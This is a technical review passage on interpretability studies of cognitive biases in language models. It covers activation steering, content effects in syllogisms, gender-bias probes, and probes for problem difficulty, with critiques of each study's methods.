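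Liu and Sreedhar used a unit-scale direction, a vector of fixed length that they multiplied by α without adjusting it to the model. If hidden states typically have a length of 10 in one model and 50 in another, a push of length 5 is half the size of a typical state in the first but only a tenth in the second. Some of their own data suggest that the push was too weak. In further tests on the final answer, the two extremes of α again gave no difference, but the intervention had also barely changed the model's next-token probabilities while it processed the prompt, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Because the intervention changed so little, the lack of a difference doesn't show that the model ignores the signal.

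Other work confirms that steering strength needs tuning. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which models judged whether an argument was valid when its conclusion conflicted with common belief. Values of α around 0.4 to 0.6 worked best, and fluency deteriorated markedly from 0.8 upwards. These values may not be on the same scale as Liu and Sreedhar's, but they show how narrow the useful range can be.

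The layer also matters, because R1-Distill-Llama-8B has 32 layers and adding a vector at layer 31 leaves almost no later processing that could turn it into different reasoning. This objection is weaker for the other layers if they were earlier.

A long chain of thought could also weaken or remove the effect. When Llama answers briefly, the added vector acts on the few tokens that contain the answer. R1-Distill writes many more tokens first, and its answer can draw on all of them. Once it has written "2x + 100 = 110, so x = 5", a slight push towards 10 cents may not be enough to change the answer. The vector is still added at every token, but a direction that separates trap questions from controls at the end of the prompt may not separate them in the middle of a calculation.

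If the vector came from Llama, another possible explanation is that R1-Distill might encode the distinction along a different direction. This explanation is mostly ruled out if the vector came from R1-Distill's own probe. The abstract is compatible with either procedure, because Liu and Sreedhar describe a direction that fails to transfer but also say they applied the same protocol at R1-Distill's own best layer.

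Steering with a fixed vector can also fail on models without reasoning training. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025), a fixed vector raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B on syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, from 58.17% to 73.56%. It didn't work on Llama 3.2 3B or on one of the smaller Qwen 2.5 models, neither of which is reasoning-tuned. Two ordinary models from the same family can respond as differently to a fixed vector as Llama and R1-Distill do. Because Llama and R1-Distill are the only steered pair, it is hard to attribute the difference between them to reasoning training.

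Liu and Sreedhar conclude only that a fixed, unit-scale probe direction that steers Llama can fail to give comparable control over R1-Distill, even when the bias distinction remains linearly decodable. They don't rule out that steering could work with a calibrated push that changes during generation, with interventions at many layers together, with nonlinear methods, or with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at once.

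### Qwen's thinking switch

The study also includes Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off, so both modes use the same weights. The geometry that separated the bias classes at the end of the prompt in one mode still did not transfer to the other. Training can't be the cause. The likely cause is the template, because the empty thinking block changes the last tokens of the prompt. In a pair of differently trained models, the same result could easily be mistaken for evidence that training had changed how the distinction was encoded.

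Liu and Sreedhar therefore don't present the result as evidence of a bias representation that exists independently of the template. They also found that the linear separability of the classes varied over the course of Qwen's chain of thought, but they don't interpret the changes as stages of reasoning.

Template effects also complicate the comparison between Llama and R1-Distill, which use different chat formats. If a probe failed to transfer between them, a researcher would have to check whether the weights or the formatting caused the failure. A probe can also detect only formatting or instructions. *CogBias* (2026) reports one design in which the probe could succeed just by detecting that an instruction was present.

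### Siblings, and before-and-after pairs

Liu and Sreedhar rightly call R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct siblings, since both descend from Llama 3.1 and neither was trained from the other. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to follow requests. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B on reasoning samples from R1, and haliseker's blog post *Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?* puts the number of samples at about 800,000.

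Comparing these two models mixes the effects of two kinds of training. Both started from the same base model, but Llama then went through Meta's instruction training and R1-Distill through DeepSeek's distillation. A difference in their hidden states could therefore come from either one. For example, if instruction training had strengthened the link between the bias direction and the answer, Llama would respond to steering and R1-Distill would not, even though reasoning training had removed nothing. Testing the base model in the same way would help to distinguish these cases.

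DeepSeek started its 70-billion-parameter Llama distillation from an instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The two models form a before-and-after pair, although Liu and Sreedhar did not test them.

The drop from 19.6% to 0.4% in OLMo may also not be due to reasoning training alone. Liu and Sreedhar describe the Instruct and Think models as having matched architectures, but that doesn't establish whether one was trained from the other. If they branched from a common base or an intermediate version, other differences in their training could have contributed to the drop. Probing versions saved before and after each training stage would be a stronger test.

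A distilled model may also be a poor stand-in for reasoning models in general. *Hán Dān Xué Bú (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* compares 14 models on how closely their effort tracks difficulty for humans. The correlation was 0.64 for models that learned to reason by reinforcement learning, but 0.34 for student models trained to imitate them, which was lower than for the same students before distillation. The distilled models seem to have learned to write at length without learning when length is useful. So even if R1-Distill doesn't use its own signal about trap questions, a model trained by reinforcement learning might.

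### Bias in larger behavioural tests

Larger tests only partly support the idea that reasoning-tuned models resist tempting answers. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on eight biases and collected more than 2.8 million responses. They wrote 220 scenario templates with psychologists, filled in each template 25 different ways, and presented every scenario at five levels of detail. Their resistance score, from 0 to 1, is the share of responses that were not biased, whether or not they were correct.

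| Bias | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.542 | 0.551 | 0.650 | 0.624 |
| Availability | 0.857 | 0.792 | 0.940 | 0.949 |
| Confirmation | 0.919 | 0.783 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Framing | 0.415 | 0.705 | 0.697 | 0.717 |
| Overattribution | 0.679 | 0.714 | 0.837 | 0.726 |
| Prospect theory | 0.512 | 0.573 | 0.635 | 0.693 |
| Representativeness | 0.408 | 0.357 | 0.506 | 0.417 |
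| Interpretation | 0.572 | 0.584 | 0.674 | 0.799 |
| Average | 0.613 | 0.632 | 0.740 | 0.738 |

The distilled and ordinary Llama models have almost the same average score at both sizes because large differences on individual biases cancel out. At 8 billion parameters, the distilled model does much better on framing and clearly worse on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Without framing, its average would be 0.622 against Llama's 0.641. At 70 billion parameters, where the comparison is actually of the same model before and after distillation, resistance to framing barely changed. Resistance rose most for interpretation bias, reading something good or bad into an ambiguous event, and fell most for overattribution, explaining behaviour by character instead of circumstances.

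Representativeness bias, or judging likelihood by resemblance to a stereotype, got worse with distillation at both model sizes. Psychologists have traditionally used representativeness to explain base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy, the two biases to which Liu and Sreedhar found R1-Distill still vulnerable. But Knipper and colleagues use a different kind of question. For example, they ask which of two people is a therapist when one wears overalls and the other a dress shirt, and the unbiased answer is that it could be either.

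Distilled Qwen models did better, with the 32-billion-parameter version averaging 0.780 against 0.694 for Qwen2.5-32B. Knipper and colleagues report a consistent advantage for reasoning models only on framing. Their scoring may also be less reliable for long responses, because it finds mentions of each option and classifies the surrounding words as positive or negative. A chain of thought that includes arguments for both options before the final choice creates more chances for error.

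Reasoning models may even be more sensitive to some superficial cues. *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) describes a test that put the words "let me think" just before the wrong answer in two-option questions. On 100 history questions, accuracy fell from 70% to 64% in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model but rose from 77% to 81% in the full R1. These changes of four to six questions, in opposite directions, are weak evidence that reasoning models in general are easier to sway.

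The strongest evidence that thinking reduces a bias comes from an experiment in which the weights stay the same. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when new evidence defeats it. Each conversation starts with general rules about invented entities, such as "Kitylu", so that a model can't answer from memory. New facts then arrive one at a time, and after each one the model answers yes, no or unknown to whether a given statement follows.

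Confirmation bias appears as a gap between the model's accuracy after a fact that supports the statement and its accuracy after a fact that defeats it, measured only when its previous answer was yes. On rules that hold unless an exception arises, Qwen3-32B's gap was 67.0 percentage points with thinking off and 0.8 points with thinking on. On problems where properties pass down a hierarchy of categories, the gap fell from 30 points to about 7. The comparison is imperfect because the model's earlier answers in each mode determine which turns count, but that can hardly explain a change this large.

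GPT-5-mini was the only other reasoning configuration that Sadhu and colleagues tested. Its gap was 0.668 on the same problems about rules with exceptions, nearly identical to Qwen's gap without thinking, but almost zero on the hierarchy problems. Whether reasoning removes the bias seems to depend on the model and the type of problem, and two configurations are too few to show why.

### Noticing a conflict and giving the intuitive answer anyway

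Sadhu and colleagues also asked the models whether each new fact strengthened the statement, weakened it or had no effect. When a fact defeated a statement that GPT-5-mini had accepted, the model correctly classified the fact as weakening 95.4% of the time but gave the right answer about the statement only 20.3% of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. Sadhu and colleagues call this a "know-but-don't-output" pattern.

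The name may overstate what the test can show about the models. The researchers asked about the statement before asking about the fact's effect, so a model could have worked out the effect only after giving its first answer. When the researchers reversed the order, Qwen3-32B without thinking labelled only 41.4% of defeating facts correctly, down from 80.3%, and its confirmation bias increased. Three of the four Gemma models also became much worse at labelling defeating facts. Much of the models' apparent knowledge therefore depended on answering the question about the statement first.

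Psychologists call a similar gap in people "conflict detection without correction". Brisson and colleagues describe longer response times and lower confidence in people who fall for a trap, which suggests that they register something is wrong but don't fix it.

Researchers often interpret such results through dual-process theories, which distinguish fast intuition from slower deliberation. Beucler, Purcell and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Modeling of Heuristic and Base-rate Integration in Reasoning*, cite base-rate neglect as a key case that these theories aim to explain. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, offer a rival account of the same kind of evidence, in which people complete familiar patterns.

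A model whose hidden states separate lure items from controls, but which still gives the tempting answer, looks like a person who has noticed the conflict. The human evidence is stronger in one respect, because lower confidence and longer response times show that whatever people registered affected their behaviour. A probe score alone can't show this for a model. A closer comparison would test whether a model assigns less probability to its tempting answer on a lure item than to the same kind of answer on a control, and whether the probe score predicts the difference.

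Response time has no direct equivalent when a model answers immediately, because every token passes through the same layers however hard the question is. A model can spend longer on a problem only by writing more. Reasoning models write more on harder problems, much as people take longer over them. But *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) finds that, on the same problem, a reasoning model spends more tokens when it gets the answer wrong than when it gets it right, while people spend less time on failed attempts and tend to give up early. A long chain on a trap question may therefore mean that the model is stuck, whereas a long pause in a person is more often a sign that the extra effort is helping.

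Models don't share all of people's biases. When people learn that one possible cause of an event was present, they usually lower their estimate of how likely an alternative cause is by less than they should. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, most of the language models tested did not show this bias, and their judgments followed the stated causal rules more closely than people's did. People seemed to allow for causes the problem hadn't mentioned.

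## Chain-of-thought prompting with the weights unchanged

When Sadhu and colleagues turned on thinking in Qwen3-32B without changing its weights, the model's confirmation bias almost disappeared on one set of problems. They examined only the model's answers. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) examined both answers and hidden states in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. They gave ten models the same logic problems with two prompts, one asking for a direct answer and the other for step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning made most of the models much less biased, but the internal pattern that seemed to explain the bias stayed about the same.

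### The content effect

A syllogism is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. In this study, a conclusion is plausible if it is true in the real world. People and language models tend to confuse validity with plausibility, accepting invalid arguments with plausible conclusions and rejecting valid arguments with implausible ones. Psychologists call this the content effect.

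The argument "all canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid but implausible. Its conclusion is false, but if the premises were true, every canine would be both a dog and a cat. The argument "no dogs are cats, and no canines are cats, so some dogs are canines" is invalid but plausible. Its conclusion is true, but the premises don't establish that any dog is a canine. Both are lure items, because judging their validity by the plausibility of the conclusion would give the wrong answer. Arguments whose validity and plausibility agree serve as controls.

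Bertolazzi and colleagues built 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 possible types of premise pair and tested the models on 30% of them. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, it correctly judged every valid argument with a plausible conclusion, but only 60.9% of those with an implausible one, a gap of 39.1 points. For invalid arguments, it was right on 98.0% with implausible conclusions and 67.5% with plausible ones, a gap of 30.5 points. The content effect is the average of the two gaps, expressed as a fraction. It was 0.348, where 0 means plausibility makes no difference, and fell to 0.095 with chain-of-thought reasoning.

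| Model | Content effect, direct | Content effect, chain of thought | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.418 | 0.147 | 75.7% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.348 | 0.095 | 81.6% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.213 | 0.017 | 86.5% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.063 | 0.064 | 90.9% | 95.6% |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.182 | 0.021 | 87.3% | 97.5% |

Qwen3-32B is the exception. It had little bias to begin with, and reasoning improved its accuracy without reducing that bias.

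### Two vectors that stay aligned

Bertolazzi and colleagues studied how a model represents validity by recording its hidden state at the last position before its verdict. At each layer, they computed a validity vector by subtracting the average state for arguments the model judged invalid from the average for those it judged valid. They computed a plausibility vector in the same way from a separate task, in which the model judged whether each of 1,056 conclusions, shown on its own, was true or false. To capture the model's own classification, they grouped the states by its verdicts rather than by the correct answers.

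They then steered the model with each vector, adding it when the verdict was negative and subtracting it when the verdict was positive. Steering reversed nearly every verdict when applied in the late layers and almost none in the early layers. The results differed little between prompts.

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the layers where steering worked well, the validity and plausibility vectors had a similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 for Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B. A vector for whether one term is broader than another had a similarity of only 0.10 to 0.13 with the validity vector, and a vector for harmlessness had −0.12 to −0.17. Across the ten models, the content effect was significantly lower with chain-of-thought prompting (p < 0.01), but the similarity between the validity and plausibility vectors did not differ significantly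 between prompts (p = 0.625).

Each vector could also change the other kind of judgement. Adding the plausibility vector made models call invalid arguments valid, and adding the validity vector made them call false statements true. At the most effective layer, this steering reversed more than 75% of verdicts in nine of the ten models and about half in Qwen3-4B. The effect occurred with both prompts.

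Models with more similar vectors were also more biased. Bertolazzi and colleagues used three wordings of each prompt, which gave 60 combinations of model and prompt. They excluded three in which a small model mostly answered directly despite the instruction to reason. Leaving aside a small adjustment for each model, their regression on the other 57 gives

content effect = −0.260 + 0.557 × similarity + 0.188 (for direct answers only).

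At a similarity of 0.6, the regression predicts a content effect of about 0.26 for direct answers and 0.07 after reasoning. The similarity between the vectors would have to fall by 0.188/0.557 ≈ 0.34 to produce the same reduction, but Bertolazzi and colleagues found no significant change in similarity. If the regression is right, reasoning must reduce the bias mainly in some other way.

The evidence that the alignment is unchanged is weaker than the evidence that the bias falls. A non-significant difference among ten models doesn't show that the difference is zero, and the test Bertolazzi and colleagues used doesn't account for the same models appearing in both groups. The regression also assumes that similarity has the same effect with both prompts, so it doesn't separately test whether similarity predicts the bias that remains after reasoning. The 95% interval for the effect of similarity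 is wide, from 0.100 to 1.014.

### What a state just before the verdict can show

Bertolazzi and colleagues read only the last position before the verdict, which is at the end of the prompt when the model answers directly and at the end of the chain of thought when it reasons. By the end of the chain, the model has usually written out whether the conclusion follows. They acknowledge that reading only this position doesn't show how validity and plausibility develop through the chain. They suggest that this development may explain why reasoning reduces the bias while the vectors stay aligned.

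Like the final-layer states that Wang and colleagues compared, the vectors may partly reflect what the model is about to write, since they are derived from its own verdicts and work only in late layers. "Valid" and "true" both express approval, so the model may be in a similar state when it is about to write either word. If so, the alignment would persist however much the model reasoned. The control tasks show that two-way choices don't generally produce such alignment, but they don't rule out this explanation, because choosing between a broader and a narrower term doesn't involve approval. The link between similarity and bias, however, suggests that the vectors capture more than the choice of word.

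When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, many of its final states lay near the boundary between valid and invalid, even in late layers. After it reasoned, the states formed tighter and more clearly separated groups. This change would be expected if the model had already written its conclusion, so it doesn't show that the model represented the question differently before reasoning. The instruction to think step by step could still have caused such a difference, because it comes before the argument.

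Neither vector measures whether a question is a lure item, because that depends on the conflict between validity and plausibility. Let v be 1 for a valid argument and −1 for an invalid one, and let p code plausibility the same way. Controls have v = p, and lure items have v = −p. If a state held only these two numbers, a linear probe would give each item a score of av + bp for some weights a and b. Controls would score a + b or −(a + b), and lure items a − b or −(a − b). With equal numbers of each kind, both groups are symmetric around zero, so the AUC is 0.5 whatever the weights. Even if a model represented validity and plausibility perfectly, a linear probe might therefore be unable to detect the conflict. The probe would succeed only if the model also represented the conflict. Bertolazzi and colleagues did not test whether it does.

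### Probes on gender-bias questions

Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, studied questions where the tempting answer follows a gender stereotype. In one, a woman and a man stayed behind after an event, and the model has to decide who was acting irrationally. The options are the woman, the man and "Can't be determined", which is correct. The researchers tested five models with and without "Let's think step by step" after the question.

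Reasoning raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on one dataset from 64.5% to 94.8%, but on a set of questions about money it lowered the accuracy of QwQ, a reasoning-tuned model, from 85.1% to 68.1%. The researchers limited every chain to 200 tokens, which may have cut off QwQ's reasoning before it reached a conclusion. The paper's figures for the Qwen2.5 models are inconsistent. For Qwen2.5-7B with chain-of-thought prompting on the first dataset, one table gives an accuracy of 97.3% and another gives 55.1%.

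Pearman and colleagues trained small neural networks, rather than linear probes, to predict from a model's internal states whether it chose the stereotype, its opposite or "unknown". A probe's fidelity is the share of held-out questions on which its prediction matches the model's answer. They focused on the StereoSet dataset and trained a separate probe for each prompt at four layers of each model.

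| Model | Layers | Fidelity, direct | Fidelity, chain of thought | "Unknown" answers, direct | "Unknown" answers, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8, 13, 16, 20 | 93%, 93%, 90%, 100% | 62%, 87%, 82%, 85% | 80% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10, 13, 25, 36 | 63%, 58%, 90%, 98% | 80%, 65%, 83%, 98% | 75% | 68% |
| QwQ | 10, 13, 25, 36 | 78%, 85%, 85%, 90% | 70%, 70%, 78%, 85% | 63% | 63% |

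On StereoSet, fidelity fell at every layer tested in Qwen2.5-7B and QwQ, but in Qwen2.5-32B it rose at the two earliest layers tested and fell at only one. On CrowS-Pairs, it rose at all four layers of Qwen2.5-32B. The StereoSet differences are imprecise because each test used only about 40 questions. The drops for QwQ amount to two to six answers.

On two other datasets, Qwen2.5-32B chose "unknown" so often that the researchers excluded its probes. In one test set, 99.8% of its answers were "unknown", so a probe could reach 99.8% fidelity by always predicting that answer. Several probes reached that figure but failed to detect the rare biased answers.

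Fidelity could be lower after reasoning for at least three reasons. The signal may be weaker, with the states that lead to different answers now closer together. It may instead have changed, for example by moving to a layer that the researchers didn't probe or into a form that a small probe can't easily learn. A simple rotation wouldn't lower fidelity, because the researchers trained a new probe for each prompt. The third possibility is that the signal is just as clear but the probe is worse at detecting it. StereoSet has only 255 questions, about 180 of them for training, and each chain of thought adds its own wording to the states, so the probe has to learn the same pattern from data with more irrelevant variation.

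The labels change as well, because the models answer some questions differently after reasoning. A probe that always predicted "unknown" would be right for 80% of questions when the labels come from Qwen2.5-7B's direct answers, but for only 74% when they come from its answers after reasoning. Comparing only the questions that a model answered the same way with both prompts would remove this problem. Training the probes on more questions would help show whether they had too little data.

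It is also unclear which states the probes read. According to the paper's main text, they come from tokens in the reasoning chain, but according to its appendix, they come from the last token of a text to which the researchers had already added the model's answer. If the appendix is correct, a probe could succeed partly by detecting that answer. Pearman and colleagues acknowledge that data leakage may have inflated their results.

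They also compared how strongly the models' attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between positions, attended to stereotypical and anti-stereotypical words. Reasoning made this attention more balanced overall, but fidelity was high whether a layer attended to these words strongly or only a little. They conclude from this that chain-of-thought prompting has a shallow effect and leaves the model's internal treatment of gender bias in place. The probes can't support so broad a conclusion because they only predict the model's answer, which its late states have to encode however the model reached it. They don't test whether the model represents a stereotype that it later rejects.

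### Correcting syllogisms without a chain of thought

If hidden states already contain the information needed to resist a tempting conclusion, steering might make a model use it without written reasoning. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* tests this on syllogisms. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state before incorrect verdicts from the average before correct ones, then added a multiple of the resulting vector to the hidden state at the last prompt token.

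When the prompt contained no worked examples, this fixed vector failed on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B because any fixed setting improved accuracy on one kind of argument and reduced it on the other. Adding the vector improved accuracy on invalid arguments, while subtracting it improved accuracy on valid ones.

The researchers solved this by choosing for each argument whether to add or subtract the vector. Their method, K-CAST, finds the stored training arguments whose hidden states are most similar to those of the new argument. It subtracts the vector if most of these stored arguments are valid and adds it otherwise. This raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 77.8% to 92.6% and cut its content effect from 17.5 to 4.0 points. For Qwen 2.5 3B, accuracy stayed at 85.3% and the content effect fell from 7.1 to 5.2 points. The content effect here is measured slightly differently from Bertolazzi's.

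To choose the direction, K-CAST has to estimate whether the argument is valid, which is the question the model is asked. Llama's improvement therefore suggests that its hidden states contained information about validity that it didn't fully use when answering directly. However, the training and test arguments come from the same set of logical templates, so K-CAST may have succeeded by recognising familiar forms. The study had no chain-of-thought condition, so it doesn't show whether written reasoning uses the same information.

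Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to correct the bias without chain-of-thought reasoning. They subtracted a model's average state when judging plausibility from its average state when judging validity, and added 1.5 times the difference at one layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, slightly lower than with chain-of-thought prompting. But accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, compared with 94.6% after reasoning. Adding the difference spread the errors more evenly across plausible and implausible conclusions but removed few of them, so reasoning must do more than stop plausibility from influencing the verdict.

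### Tempting answers in the early layers

An earlier paper, *Deep and Shallow Thinking in a Single Forward Pass* (Hu and Franke, 2024), looked for signs of a tempting answer within a single pass through the model. It tested models on cognitive reflection problems without letting them write out any reasoning. It used the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-prediction step to the hidden state of an intermediate layer to estimate roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. The results suggested that the tempting answer was ahead of the correct one in early layers even when the final answer was correct. This resembles Frederick's observation that people often wrote 10 cents and then crossed it out.

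A larger follow-up, *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025), tested 18 language models that had not been instruction-tuned and found this pattern in some tasks but not others. One task was to name capitals, such as that of Illinois, where Chicago competes with the correct answer, Springfield. OLMo-2 13B favoured the incorrect city in its middle layers and the capital in its later ones. GPT-2 favoured the incorrect city throughout, while Llama-3.1 405B favoured the capital throughout.

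On syllogisms, however, a conflict between validity and belief did not make the models swing more strongly towards the wrong answer before settling on the right one. The models did generally need more layers to settle on the right answer when there was a conflict, but this layer count partly reflects accuracy, because a question gets the maximum count if the model never settles on the right answer. Hu and colleagues' results still suggest that a model can process questions with a tempting answer differently from other questions before it writes anything, at least in some tasks and model sizes.

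### What the chain's hidden states add

Other researchers have copied hidden states or features from a chain-of-thought run into a direct-prompt run. These experiments concern how models reach correct answers, not how they represent difficulty, but they help show what reasoning adds when the weights stay the same.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, used sparse autoencoders to break down the hidden states of two small Pythia models into features while the models solved grade-school mathematics problems. Moving a few features from the chain-of-thought run into the direct-answer run made the correct answer more likely in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but had no reliable effect in the 70-million-parameter model. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), changing one or a few features at the first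 generated token made six models reason coherently even when prompted for a direct answer. A chain-of-thought prompt may therefore work partly by starting a process that the model can already carry out.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) replaced the last hidden state of each question's direct prompt with hidden states from the chain, one at a time and at the same layer, and checked whether the model then answered correctly. On average across 25 tasks, 17% of the chain's states produced a correct answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% did in Qwen 2.5 7B. A linear probe could distinguish these states from the rest, with an average AUC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

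They then averaged the successful states for each question, subtracted half the average of the unsuccessful ones, and rotated the direct prompt's last state to point in the resulting direction. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, and it generated 19 tokens per question instead of 197. Qwen's accuracy rose from 52% to 86%, compared with 77% for chain-of-thought prompting.

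These figures don't show that the model could reach such accuracy without help, because Mehrafarin and Konstas needed the correct answer to each question to decide which states had worked, and they had to generate the chain first. They also tried a hundred or more states per question, which gave many chances to get the right answer by luck, especially when there were only two options. When they averaged the directions across a task and used the average for every question, Llama's accuracy stayed at 46%. So the useful part of the chain's states seems to be specific to each question rather than a general signal that the question is hard. It may include intermediate results or the answer itself.

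## Probes for graded difficulty, before generation

If a model forms a general estimate of how hard a question is, researchers should be able to find it before the model writes anything. To look for it, they use mathematics and programming problems of graded difficulty and fit a probe that predicts each problem's difficulty score from hidden states at the end of the prompt. The conclusions they can draw from the probe depend on where the scores come from.

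### Putting a number on difficulty

The share of people who solve a problem is a misleading measure when different people attempt different problems, because strong students enter the hard competitions. Item response theory deals with this by placing people and problems on one scale. Each person has an ability θ and each problem a difficulty b. In the one-parameter version, the probability that a person solves a problem is

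P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

A person whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and one less lowers it to 27%. Suppose students of ability 0 enter one contest and students of ability 1 enter a harder one. If 27% of the first group solve a problem in their contest and 50% of the second group solve a problem in theirs, both problems have a difficulty of 1, although the raw success rates make the second look much easier. Nobody knows the students' abilities beforehand, so a program estimates abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the results.

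Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, used this method to build datasets in which every problem has a difficulty score from 0 to 1. Their AMC dataset covers several American mathematics competitions, which publish the share of students who solved each problem. Because students can guess on multiple-choice questions, the full formula has a guessing term c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

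With c = 0.25, even the weakest student solves a quarter of such problems. The score is 0.134 for an AMC item on how many cupcakes two people can frost together in five minutes, and 0.784 for one on the largest number of distinct integers in a 16 × 16 table whose rows and columns each contain at most four different integers.

Ding and colleagues rated programming problems from the contest site Codeforces with a system like the one used for chess players, treating each attempt as a game between a contestant and a problem. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they again used item response theory, but with results from thousands of language models instead of people.

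Measuring how difficult a question is for one model is simpler. Researchers run the model several times on the same question and calculate the share of correct answers. With few attempts, the result is coarse and noisy. Five attempts can only give a score of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, and a model with a true success rate of 80% will get all five right about a third of the time.

Researchers usually test a probe on graded labels with the Spearman correlation, which compares the probe's ranking of the questions with the ranking by label. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other and about 0 if they are unrelated.

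### Human difficulty across 60 models

Lugoloobi and Russell fitted such probes to 60 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they reported the correlation at the best combination of layer and chat-template token after the question. The highest correlation was 0.88 on AMC problems, 0.81 on Codeforces and 0.58 on GSM8K. Even for the two smallest models, the correlations on AMC were 0.82 and 0.84. Correlations rose slightly with model size. On the fitted curves, ten times as many parameters close about 10% of the remaining gap to a perfect correlation on AMC and about 5% on GSM8K.

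Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode what people find difficult better than what other language models find difficult. But the human labels are for AMC problems and the model-based labels are for GSM8K problems, so the difference could come from the problems themselves. AMC problems range from middle-school contests to some of the hardest school competitions, while GSM8K problems are all fairly easy and so harder to rank. The GSM8K scores also reflect human judgement to some extent. When Ding and colleagues asked people which of two problems was harder, the majority choice agreed well with the GSM8K ranking.

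The most useful results on the effect of reasoning training are in an appendix that lists each model's best score. It includes five base models, each with an instruction-tuned and an R1-distilled version. The two smallest base models are from Qwen's mathematics series.

| Base model | AMC: base | AMC: instruct | AMC: distilled | Codeforces: base | Codeforces: instruct | Codeforces: distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
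| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.824 | 0.832 | 0.833 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 0.629 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.838 | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0.564 | 0.635 | 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.841 | 0.849 | 0.851 | 0.630 | 0.616 | 0.705 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.855 | 0.850 | 0.846 | 0.592 | 0.720 | 0.718 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.860 | 0.864 | 0.871 | 0.624 | 0.757 | 0.718 |

On AMC problems, the correlations for the instruction-tuned and distilled versions never differ by more than 0.007. With 500 problems, a correlation of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.013, so these differences could easily be noise. After learning to write long reasoning by imitation, the model represented how hard humans find math problems about as readably as the base model did.

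On Codeforces, every distilled model scores 0.07 to 0.13 higher than its base model, but most instruction-tuned models also score higher than their base models. The distilled model scores higher than its instruction-tuned sibling in three of five cases, lower in one and about the same in one. The gain over the base models may come partly from the chat template, because the probe reads the model's states at the template's markers, and a base model has had little or no training on them. Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that instruction tuning is enough for a robust representation of difficulty. In their comparison on Codeforces, further specialised training raised the scores of some 7-billion-parameter models by 0.03 to 0.04 and lowered those of most 32-billion-parameter models by slightly more.

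The appendix scores are all slightly too high, because each comes from the best of many probes, chosen on the same data used to compute the score. Equal scores also don't show whether the direction changed, because the probes were fitted separately.

### Following the probes through reinforcement learning

To see what reinforcement learning does, Lugoloobi and Russell trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). In GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. The training set was 8,890 competition problems, with the easiest removed. The researchers saved a copy of the model after each of 67 steps. They tested each copy's accuracy on MATH500, 500 held-out competition problems, and fitted new AMC and GSM8K probes to it.

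Accuracy rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% at step 43. Over the run, the AMC probes held steady or improved, especially in the middle layers. The GSM8K probes got worse in most early and middle layers, in some places by half.

To test whether the probes tracked accuracy beyond this trend, Lugoloobi and Russell removed the straight-line effect of training step from both measures. Saved copies with better AMC probes than their step predicted also tended to be more accurate than their step predicted (slope +6.66, p < 0.001). For GSM8K probes, the relationship was weakly negative (slope −0.63, p = 0.022). These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because neighbouring copies are nearly identical and so aren't independent observations. Accuracy also rose and then levelled off. Subtracting a straight line leaves that curve in the data, so any other quantity with a similar curve would appear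 to track accuracy.

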